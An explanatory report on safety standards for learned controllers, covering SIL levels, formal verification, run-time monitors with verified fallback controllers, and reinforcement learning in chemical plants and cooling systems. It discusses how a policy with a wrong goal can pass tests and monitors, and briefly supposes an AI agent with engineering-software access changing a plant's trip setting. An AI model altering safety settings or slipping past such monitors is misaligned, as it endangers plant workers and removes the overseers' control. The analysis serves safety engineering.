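IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. Both grade a safety function by how rarely it may fail, on a scale of four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Failures per demand (for systems needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (for systems needed more often) |
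|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

A level belongs to a complete function, from sensor to valve. A certificate for one component doesn't settle it.

Suppose that a dangerous upset occurs in the tank 0.1 times a year, close to the best rate that HSE allows a company to claim for the controller. The shutdown system fails on 1% of demands, and so does the relief valve. The vessel bursts only if both fail during an upset:

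0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

Engineers work backward from the accident rate the company will tolerate. If that is one burst vessel in 100,000 years, and the frequency of upsets and the reliability of the relief valve together imply one in 1,000 years, the shutdown system has to reduce the risk by another factor of 100. This is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and a cautious engineer would specify SIL 2.

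A shutdown system's reliability depends on maintenance. The system may sit idle for years, so a stuck valve can go unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it. If such a fault develops once in 50 years and staff test the system every year, each fault lasts six months on average, and the system is out of action 1% of the time. Testing every two years would double that.

The multiplication also assumes that upsets are rare. Suppose a trained policy pushed the tank to its trip every week. An upset would then expose any hidden fault in the trip within days, so the relief valve would have to act alone about once in 50 years. The valve fails 1% of the time, so with the same safeguards the vessel would burst about once in 5,000 years, 20 times as often as before.

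### Why independence matters

Multiplying the two 1% figures is correct only if one safeguard's failure tells us nothing about the other's, and if neither is more likely to fail during an upset than at other times. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(shutdown fails) × P(relief valve fails, given that the shutdown system has failed)

where both probabilities apply during an upset.

Suppose the engineers mount the shutdown system's thermometer in the outlet pipe, next to the controller's. The tank's hazard study found that a thermometer there reads low when the feed pump stops, so the shutdown system would do nothing. If one dangerous upset in eleven starts with a stopped pump, the shutdown system fails on all of those and on 1% of the rest, or 10% overall. The risk rises tenfold, to once in 10,000 years, even though each thermometer is as reliable as before and would pass a bench test.

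HSE's remedies are physical separation, separate power supplies and wiring, and diverse technology. Duplicating equipment helps against random faults, but two identical devices can fail together for the same reason. The relief valve is valuable because it responds to pressure and has almost nothing in common with a thermometer.

An accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, shows that a plant can have less protection than it appears to have. Early on December 11, 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank, and the vapor exploded and injured 43 people. The tank's level gauge had stuck during the night, as it had repeatedly in the preceding months. The control room had several level alarms, but none sounded because they all relied on that gauge. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the filling automatically, but it failed because the padlock needed to hold its test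 lever in the working position was missing. Investigators found that the people who installed and operated the switch had not understood what the padlock was for.

The alarms at Buncefield added no protection against a stuck gauge. There was also a switch that was independent of the gauge, but it was bound to fail and nobody knew this. HSE's guidance calls for written procedures for returning a sensor to service after a test and checking that staff have done so.

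### What containment assumes

For the heated tank, this kind of containment is convincing because people can list the hazards, a safe state exists, the safeguard can sense the hazard in time, and the controller can't alter the safeguard. All four conditions are harder to meet for walking robots and aircraft.

Engineers can reasonably hope to list every hazard of the tank, because hot water can hurt someone in only a limited number of ways. An aircraft can stay within its well-charted limits on speed, bank angle and angle of attack and still fly into a mountain, so airlines had to add separate equipment to warn pilots about terrain. Hazards are harder still to list for a robot that walks among people, because whether a movement is dangerous depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. Limits on its speed and force prevent some injuries, but they don't prevent it from gently handing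 a kitchen knife to a small child.

The tank is easy to make safe because the water cools once the steam is cut off. Some chemical reactions cannot be made safe so simply. HSE describes reactions that need cooling and stirring throughout, so losing either can itself create the hazard. Protection then requires an active step, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, which depends on power and supplies that can also fail.

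Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall over, possibly onto someone. A better emergency stop would make it crouch before switching off, but that requires working motors, a charged battery and a controller that can still keep it balanced. An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by switching it off, because it has to be flown to a runway that may be hours away. Designers therefore rely on redundant systems, simpler backup modes and limits on what any single function can do. Boeing, for example, limited how far MCAS could move the aircraft's stabilizer.

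A trip can act too late, even on the tank. Suppose the valve opens fully and the trip's thermometer is in the outlet pipe, a minute downstream. By the time it reads 95 °C, the water in the tank has reached 107 °C. If the valve were limited to 5 points a minute, the tank would be just under 100 °C by then, so the trip would barely work. Moving the thermometer into the tank would work better. A falling robot leaves far less time. If its center of mass is a meter above the ground and it loses its balance at a lean of 2°, it reaches 15° in about 0.9 seconds, too fast for a human supervisor to react.

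The quantity a sensor measures matters as much as how fast it responds. HSE recommends detecting a failed stirrer by the torque on its shaft, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns at the right speed. It is hard to name any physical quantity that would similarly reveal that a robot has misunderstood an instruction.

A hard-wired trip on the tank satisfies the last assumption, since the controller has no connection through which to change the 95 °C setting. People can still change it, and HSE is wary of remote diagnostic systems because they can modify safety software from outside the plant. The separation is difficult to achieve in a walking robot or an aircraft, because crouching safely or flying home uses the same motors and sensors, and often the same computers, as normal operation. If the learned controller is the only thing that can keep a robot upright, the emergency stop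 depends on the controller it is supposed to guard against. An AI agent with access to a plant's engineering software could also undermine the assumption by changing the trip setting.

### Standards for machine learning in safety functions

A trained model outside the trip system does not need its own safety integrity level (SIL) if the risk calculation assumes no risk reduction from it. A model that is part of the trip system and decides when to cut off the steam does need one, and the standards contain more cautious guidance for this use.

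The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. The entry behind this summary covers only AI used to correct faults, and it was not written with modern neural networks in mind. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, since a designer may still use the technique and justify the choice.

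Engineers can measure the rate of random faults in a valve. Software instead fails systematically, in the same way every time the same conditions occur, so IEC 61508 prescribes how people should specify, write and check it, with stricter methods for higher safety integrity levels. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that these methods are not enough for machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes how to verify such a subsystem in a safety-critical application as an open question.

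Testing can't fully replace those methods. It takes about 300 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a safety function fails on less than 1% of demands, and about 3,000 to show that it fails on less than 0.1%. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the real demands. A network that had learned to recognize overheating by a proxy, such as steam on a window, could pass all 3,000 tests if the proxy was present in each.

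AI cannot currently meet the failure rates required at the highest safety integrity levels (SILs). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years and gives the interlocking on the Copenhagen Metro as an example. It reports that railways do not currently use AI for tasks where lives depend on a high SIL, such as detecting obstacles on the track.

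In January 2024, ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), a technical report that describes methods but imposes no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It also grades uses of AI from A1, in which AI makes automated decisions within a safety function, to D, in which AI has no influence on the safety function because designers have kept the two apart.

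Level D, the arrangement around the heated tank, is attractive because existing standards already cover it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes such a system. A model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators, while an independent emergency shutdown system runs on conventional safety logic. Because the two are separate, the designers can even let the model keep updating while in use.

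The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, the successor to TR 5469, is to contain actual requirements. Like TR 5469, it covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part. The series was still unfinished in 2026. On April 11 that year, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples.

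A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly ready. Voting closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A 2025 draft sorted AI software into three classes. Broadly, existing safety standards can handle class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. The draft of the first part (BSI, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*) covers class I directly and class II only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. If the final edition keeps this scheme, it will depend on TS 22440, which is unfinished, for much of machine learning.

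The ISO (2021) report on risk assessment for machinery covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits and excludes applications designed to go beyond them.

### European machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It covers machines including walking robots in factories, but not aircraft. Several of its rules make the assumptions behind containment legal requirements. A machine with "self-evolving" behavior must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from how its behavior is meant to evolve. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning, and nothing may impede stopping. Moving parts also must not fall, so the maker of a walking robot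 can't comply simply by cutting the power.

An outside body has to assess machine learning with self-evolving behavior if it performs a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

The EU's AI Act was to add a second set of rules, covering matters such as data quality and human oversight. In July 2026, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI removed machinery from the direct scope of those rules. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

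Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of European trade unions that this leaves workers in limbo for two years. The delay is a weak argument for keeping machinery under the AI Act, because the Omnibus also postponed the Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to the same date. Their other concern, that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry over the safeguards, is better founded.

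The Machinery Regulation also leaves a basic term, "self-evolving", out of its list of 38 definitions. A network that keeps learning on the factory floor plainly qualifies, but it is unclear whether the term covers one that stopped learning before delivery, as most trained policies do.

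## What verifying a controller proves

Tests can miss a learned proxy, such as the steam on the window, because they only sample the conditions that a controller will meet. Verification covers every case in a stated range. An engineer specifies a property, such as "the temperature returns to its setpoint", builds a mathematical model of the plant with its controller attached, and proves that the model has the property. The result is as certain as any other theorem, but it applies only to the model.

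### A reactor that can run away

The heated tank settles by itself if nobody moves the valve, so a less forgiving plant makes a better example. In some reactors, the reaction gives off more heat as it gets hotter. Let x be the number of degrees by which such a reactor is above its setpoint. Without control, x grows by 20% a minute. The controller can heat or cool the reactor by up to 1 °C a minute:

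x(next) = 1.2x + u, where u = −0.7x, limited to between −1 and 1

When x is within 1.43 of zero, the limit has no effect and x(next) = 0.5x, so the deviation halves every minute. Above 1.43, the cooling runs at full power and x(next) = 1.2x − 1, so the deviation shrinks only if x is less than 5. The same holds below the setpoint with the signs reversed.

A reactor that starts 4 °C above its target therefore takes seven minutes to cool to 1.4 °C above it, and the deviation then halves every minute. One that starts 6 °C above is 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73 °C above after one, two and three minutes, and it keeps getting hotter even though the cooling runs at full power throughout.

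Few systems are simple enough to follow by hand like this. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that doesn't require it. The engineer looks for a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. In the version that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, V must fall by at least a fixed fraction κ,

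V(x(next)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

throughout a set of states that the system cannot leave. For the reactor, V = |x| will do. Within 4 °C of the setpoint, it falls by at least 5% a minute, because 1.2 − 1/4 = 0.95. Within 4.9 °C it falls by at least 0.4%. At exactly 5 °C it doesn't fall at all.

A system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to reach its target. Here the region covers all temperatures within 5 °C of the setpoint, so the proof also gives the engineer an operating envelope. A shutdown system that acted at 6 °C from the setpoint could not rely on this controller to bring the temperature back.

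The envelope depends on the model. If the deviation really grows by 30% a minute, the controller fails beyond 3.3 °C, and a reactor that was proved safe at 4 °C runs away. Engineers can allow for some model error in advance, as they do with stability margins. For example, if unpredictable disturbances can add or subtract up to 0.1 °C a minute, the provable envelope shrinks from 5 to 4.5 °C, and the proof guarantees only that the temperature will end up within 0.2 °C of the setpoint.

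### A proof can have the wrong target

None of this shows that zero was the right target. The proof is still correct even if the catalyst has aged and the product now needs a reactor 4 °C hotter.

A trained controller can also have a target that nobody chose. Suppose training had produced u = 1 − 0.7x, with the same limits. This controller holds the reactor at x = 2, where u is −0.4 and the next value of x is 1.2 × 2 − 0.4 = 2. The distance |x − 2| falls every minute from any start between −5 and 5. It is therefore as stable as the first controller, with the same region of attraction, but it settles 2 °C too hot.

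Whether verification would reveal the wrong target depends on which property the engineer tries to prove. Trying to prove that x goes to zero would immediately produce a counterexample, since a reactor that starts at x = 2 stays there. But the engineer could prove that the temperature settles, or that it stays within 5 °C of the setpoint, without discovering that the target is wrong.

The same applies to the policy that holds the heated tank at 80 °C regardless of the setpoint. An engineer could treat the setpoint as another variable and try to prove that the temperature converges to it for every setpoint from 60 to 90 °C. The attempt would fail at 70 °C, even if nobody had thought to test that setpoint. Verification can rule out goal misgeneralization, but only if people can write the goal as a formula and the network is small enough to verify.

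### Reachable sets and barrier functions

Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach from a given set of starting states. If the reactor starts between 3 and 4 °C too hot, it will be between 2.6 and 3.8 °C too hot after one minute and between 2.12 and 3.56 °C too hot after two. To prove it stays less than 4.5 °C too hot for an hour, an engineer checks 60 such ranges.

The exact range for a neural network is usually too hard to compute, so programs compute a larger one that is certain to contain it. The extra width can ruin the analysis. Suppose x is between −1 and 1. Then 1.2x is between −1.2 and 1.2, u is between −0.7 and 0.7, and adding the two ranges gives −1.9 to 1.9. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, because u always has the opposite sign to x. Adding the ranges ignores this, so the computed range nearly doubles in a minute while the true one halves.

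The verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial, α,β-CROWN, avoids much of this by using straight lines in x as its bounds. For the reactor, these give the exact answer. When the bounds are too loose, the program splits the range into pieces and bounds each one again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor.

A control barrier function is a way to prove that a system stays within limits, whatever it is trying to achieve there. The function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. From every safe state, some permitted action must keep h from falling too fast:

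dh/dt ≥ −α·h

For the reactor, which moves in one-minute steps, the equivalent condition is that h may shrink by at most a fixed fraction each minute. To keep the reactor less than 4 °C above its setpoint, take h = 4 − x and let it shrink by at most half each minute, which requires u ≤ 2 − 0.7x. At x = 3 the action can be at most −0.1, so if a learned controller outputs +0.5, a filter replaces it with −0.1. At x = 4 the action must be −0.8 or lower, which the cooling can deliver. The filter could not enforce a limit of 6 °C, because holding the reactor there takes −1.2, which is more than the cooling can deliver.

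The controller that settles 2 °C too hot never triggers this filter, since 1 − 0.7x is always less than 2 − 0.7x. In more complicated plants, finding h is difficult, and researchers often train a network to represent it. They then have to prove that the network is a valid barrier function. According to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), the heavy computation this proof requires is arguably the main drawback of the approach.

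### What engineers can verify now

The reactor's controller is already a small neural network. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Limiting a command v to between −1 and 1 takes two of them:

limit(v) = −1 + ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1)

These units divide the temperatures into three regions, and in each region the controller follows a straight line. The proof above dealt with the regions one at a time. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does the same on a much larger scale. It represents V as a ReLU network, lists the network's regions, and checks in each one that V decreases under the plant's exact equations. When it finds a state where V doesn't decrease, it adds that state to the training data and trains V again.

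Listing the regions can be a large job. One network in their tests, with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units, had 6.4 million regions, and their program found them all in under 16 minutes. They also proved that checking a function V of this kind is co-NP-complete. Broadly, this means a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists.

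Other researchers have tried larger plants. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers together with their functions V. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran reachability programs on 12 standard problems. The rows for their report show results from CORA, one of these programs.

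| Plant | State variables | Result | Computing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Proof of stability for joint angles within 22.5° | 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proof of a region of attraction | 21 hours | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unresolved | 95 seconds | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof that it cannot leave a certain set of states | 58 hours | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
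| Quadrotor | 12 | Proof that it reaches the required altitude within 5 seconds | 33 seconds | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Quadrotor | 12 | No proof, but over a million simulated flights all converged | Not given | Li and colleagues, 2025 |

The 12-variable proof was quick because it covers much less than a Lyapunov proof. It follows the quadrotor for only the first five seconds, from a limited set of starting states in which all angles and rotation rates are zero. A Lyapunov proof has to cover the whole region and holds for all time.

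In the 12-variable case without a proof, a longer search often still found states where V failed to fall, so the certificate was not valid. The quadrotor wouldn't necessarily crash from those states, and the simulated flights suggest it wouldn't. In the docking problem, simulations also looked stable while the computed range of states grew out of control, as in the crude sum for the reactor. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence against a controller.

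The controllers in these proofs are small. The robot arm's controller has four layers of 64 units, and the one in the five-second proof has three layers. The number of state variables is at least as serious an obstacle as the size of the controller. Dividing the range of each of four variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 boxes to check, and doing the same for 12 variables gives a trillion. Good programs avoid checking most of them, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that the computation its own method requires still grows rapidly with the number of variables and can become intractable.

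Engineers can make verification easier by training controllers to be verifiable. In a navigation problem from the same competition, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Verification research also covers far larger networks, but the properties it checks are narrower. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The task is to check whether small changes to the pixels of one particular picture can change the label the classifier gives it. The classifier doesn't control a plant or make a sequence of decisions.

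The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. For these models, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its full range. The classifier that recognizes wolves by snow could satisfy such a property for every wolf picture in a test set, because changes that small don't remove the snow.

### Handing over to a verified controller

If the learned controller is too complicated to verify, engineers can verify a simpler one and keep it ready to take over, an approach called run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and lists later uses in flight control and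 spacecraft. Unlike a hardware shutdown, the safe controller keeps the plant running.

The reactor's original controller could be the safe one, since its region of attraction is known. Suppose the monitor checks the temperature once a minute but can't read the learned controller's next command. The worst possible command is full heating, which takes x to 1.2x + 1. To guarantee that x will still be below 5 a minute later, the monitor has to switch to the original controller once x reaches 3.3. If it can read each command u before it takes effect, it needs to switch only when 1.2x + u would reach 5.

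If the engineers had proved safety only within 4 °C, the first monitor would have to switch at 2.5 °C. A weaker proof about the safe controller therefore narrows the range in which the learned one can operate. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots by preparing several safe controllers and computing their safe regions for the current situation. Their system kept a robot safe both when its main controller had learned by imitation and when they deliberately introduced faults.

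The scheme needs a model good enough to predict the next state, a limit on something sensors can measure, and a fallback that works from any state the learned controller leaves the plant in. The reactor has all three. A household robot may lack a measurable limit, because all its sensor readings can be normal while it puts the wrong medicine on the table.

According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), run-time filters for vehicles have mostly dealt with avoiding collisions, staying on the road and similar matters. The paper's method also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas and stay within its remaining budget. This would catch some wrong goals, but only because people have written the mission as quantities a program can check.

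Some safety layers borrow ideas from Lyapunov without a proof. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained a network to assign costs to a policy's actions in a simulated polymer reactor, and nudged each action toward a lower cost. They compare the cost surface to an energy landscape that guides the plant to safety, but they did not train it as a Lyapunov function. The corrected policy controlled the simulated reactor well, which is useful test evidence but not a proof.

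### A statistical alternative

Most industrial plants have more than four state variables, so another approach is to settle for a statistical guarantee. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that examines a finished policy in simulation and then approves it, refuses it or abstains. If it abstains, the plant keeps using PID control or MPC.

The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which states how often the policy will meet each kind of condition. In the experiments, 70% of the contract was normal operation and 30% was stress, such as sensor noise and delays. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of situations drawn from the contract.

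The procedure looks for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and conditions in which it fails, concentrating on those that are likely under the contract. A small network uses the results to estimate the risk p that the policy is unsafe. Because the estimate could be too low, Jang and colleagues calibrate it on 500 other policies that they have already classified as safe or unsafe. Each gets a score for how far its risk was underestimated, which is 1 − p for an unsafe policy and zero for a safe one. The 451st smallest score, q, becomes a safety allowance:

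- if p + q is at most 0.05, approve the policy
- if p is above 0.05, refuse it
- otherwise, abstain

An unsafe policy can get approval only if its score is higher than q. If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 501, so the chance that it is above the 451st is at most 50 in 501, or just under 10%.

The formal guarantee is only that at most 10% of all candidate policies are both unsafe and approved. If the procedure approved only a fifth of the candidates, half of the approved ones could be unsafe without violating this guarantee.

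Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables. On average, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the 14 alternatives. It gave a definite yes or no for 88.6% of policies. These figures also depend on how closely the simulators match real plants.

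They also depend on the contract. Unsafe approvals rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from it by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Repeated recalibration lowered the 19.4% to 9.2%, but somebody has to notice the change and collect new data before recalibrating.

A policy with the wrong goal can pass this procedure without any statistical bad luck. If the contract always sets the heated tank to 80 °C, the policy that ignores its setpoint never fails, so it meets the contract's standard. Even if 4% of situations had a different setpoint, the policy would fail in at most those 4%, which is under the permitted 5%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on average reward has the same weakness. An operator could write a separate contract for unusual setpoints, but would first have to suspect that they matter.

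### Extending proof to general-purpose AI

Some AI researchers want to give much more capable systems the kind of guarantee the reactor has. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. The British research agency ARIA has funded work in this direction through its £59 million Safeguarded AI program.

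A proof is appealing mainly because it covers situations missing from both training and testing, where a wrong goal would otherwise stay hidden. People also wouldn't have to understand the AI, because a very complicated AI could design a simple controller, and only the controller would need a proof.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Dickson argues that the dangers people most want to rule out, such as an AI that helps create a pathogen, involve processes too complex to model and starting conditions that nobody can measure precisely enough.

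Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact if it includes its uncertainty. For the reactor, a proof that allows for any growth rate between 10% and 30% a minute still guarantees control within 3.3 °C. But if the rate might be 70%, this controller can't reduce even the smallest deviation, so no guarantee is possible. Engineers can measure a power grid or a chemical reactor well enough to keep the uncertainty modest. Nobody has comparable bounds on how a population will respond to a persuasive message, so Dickson's objection is much stronger there.

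The closed-loop results so far also fall well short of the proposal's ambitions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible, and recommends run-time assurance to fill the gap. *GURU* applies run-time assurance to a hierarchy of AI agents by placing a rules engine between the agents and validated tools, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. This protects only what the rules and tools cover, which is much less than "all harm".

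Better verifiers would not remove the other difficulty, which is writing the specification. The two difficulties vary independently:

| Property | Can people state it precisely? | Can they prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor returns to its setpoint from within 4 °C | Yes | Yes, by hand |
| A 12-variable quadrotor returns to hovering from a large region | Yes | Not with the methods above |
| A classifier recognizes wolves | Only through stand-ins, such as tolerance of small pixel changes | Sometimes, for the stand-in |
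| A household robot does no harm | No | There is no formula to prove |

Faster computers and AI systems that write proofs can help with the last column, but the middle column is harder to improve by computation. To forbid a robot from handing a knife to a small child, for example, someone has to define "knife", "child" and "handing" in terms of the world model, and each definition is a proxy that may fail in an unusual case. Supporters can reasonably reply that a few narrow prohibitions would still be useful, just as a temperature limit is useful in a plant with many other hazards.

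If a proof succeeds and its model is accurate, the system cannot have misgeneralized in a way that violates the stated property. The specification could still be wrong, and finding such an error for a general-purpose AI would take something like a hazard study of everything the AI can affect.

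## Reinforcement learning in chemical plants and cooling systems

At a few plants, trained policies already move valves or choose setpoints. These plants are the obvious place to look for goal misgeneralization in industry. For each one, it matters what the policy measures, what it can change, who chose its objective, and what happens when it goes wrong.

### A distillation column in Japan

According to the companies involved, the first plant to adopt reinforcement learning for direct control was a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there, which runs on waste heat and steam, separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Product quality depends on keeping the liquid in the column near a target level, which rain or snow can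 suddenly disturb. PID control and more advanced methods had not kept the level steady, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

In August 2020, JSR and the automation company Yokogawa started a project to control those valves with FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. JSR chose the problem and Yokogawa built the system. The reward had to balance a steady level and good product against the use of waste heat, but Yokogawa's accounts of the project don't give the reward formula. In a Yokogawa press release (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning.

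Engineers trained the policy in a simulator they had built from the column's design data. As Yokogawa (2022) describes, they then ran it on past operating records to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data while experienced operators judged its proposals. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that for six months operators entered the proposals they accepted into the control system by hand. If engineers couldn't explain the policy's behavior, they retrained it. These checks were less formal than the statistical approval in DEPLOY-RL, but they covered more than average performance.

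The policy then controlled both valves for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. No operator had to take over, and all the product met its specification. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the policy in March 2023. The companies report that the policy used 40% less steam than operators had used to maintain the level by hand. A manager at ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the policy had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

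All these figures come from the companies that sell or use the system. The 40% figure is relative to earlier manual operation, and the companies don't describe a trial that alternated between the policy and manual operation under similar conditions. A controller that can move two valves at once, at any time, could well outperform a person who adjusts them every 15 minutes, but outsiders can't check by how much.

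The companies' accounts also differ on whether the model was replaced after a shutdown, which matters for distribution shift. The 2023 press release states that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's case study of the project, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes a new version of the model that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Otherwise, the evidence that one policy kept working after the equipment changed is weak.

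The case study also quotes plant staff. One of them received several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The staff quoted weren't worried, since the plant had its own safety instruments and they could return to normal control at any time. Those safeguards are a good reason not to fear an explosion, but they don't help an operator tell whether a strange valve movement comes from a better strategy or a wrong goal. The results do help with that, because the level stayed within 5% of its target, the product was good and steam use fell. A policy with a badly wrong goal would probably have failed at least one of those checks.

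### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several FKDPP policies jointly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. A liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs the gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it.

The engineers followed much the same procedure as in Yokkaichi. They trained the policies in a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant kept its safety functions. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, they introduced the policies in three phases and were still evaluating the result in detail when the companies announced it. Cook (2025) gives savings of 10–15% of the amine and steam and about 5% of the electricity, which are again the companies' own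 figures.

### Cooling two buildings

DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested reinforcement learning on two cooling plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and the trials in detail.

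Every five minutes the system received 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines were running. It could change 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. Ordinary controllers then applied those settings. The reward was the negative of the cooling plant's energy use. The researchers worked out 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings with Trane and the facility managers.

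The program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 limits on settings. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, predict how each combination would affect energy use and the 24 readings that have limits over the next 15 minutes, but they don't choose the settings directly. For a reading with an upper limit, the program adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and rejects the combination if the total exceeds the limit.

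Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7 °C and the average prediction for a combination of settings is 6.6 °C. Adding a standard deviation of 0.3 °C gives 6.9 °C, so the combination passes. If the standard deviation is 0.6 °C, the total is 7.2 °C and the program rejects the combination. The program scores energy use the same way, so a predicted 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10 kW beats 490 kW with a standard deviation of 30 kW. Both rules favor settings for which the networks' predictions are similar. In 5% of steps, the program instead favors settings with uncertain energy use to collect new data, but it still chooses only from combinations that passed.

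The system therefore always keeps settings within their limits, but it can keep readings within theirs only if its predictions are good enough. In the trials, it stayed within the limits on readings about as often as the old rule-based controller did. If no combination passes, or the system breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, the old controller takes over automatically. The researchers and Trane could also switch the new system off by hand, and it could then resume only after Trane flipped a switch.

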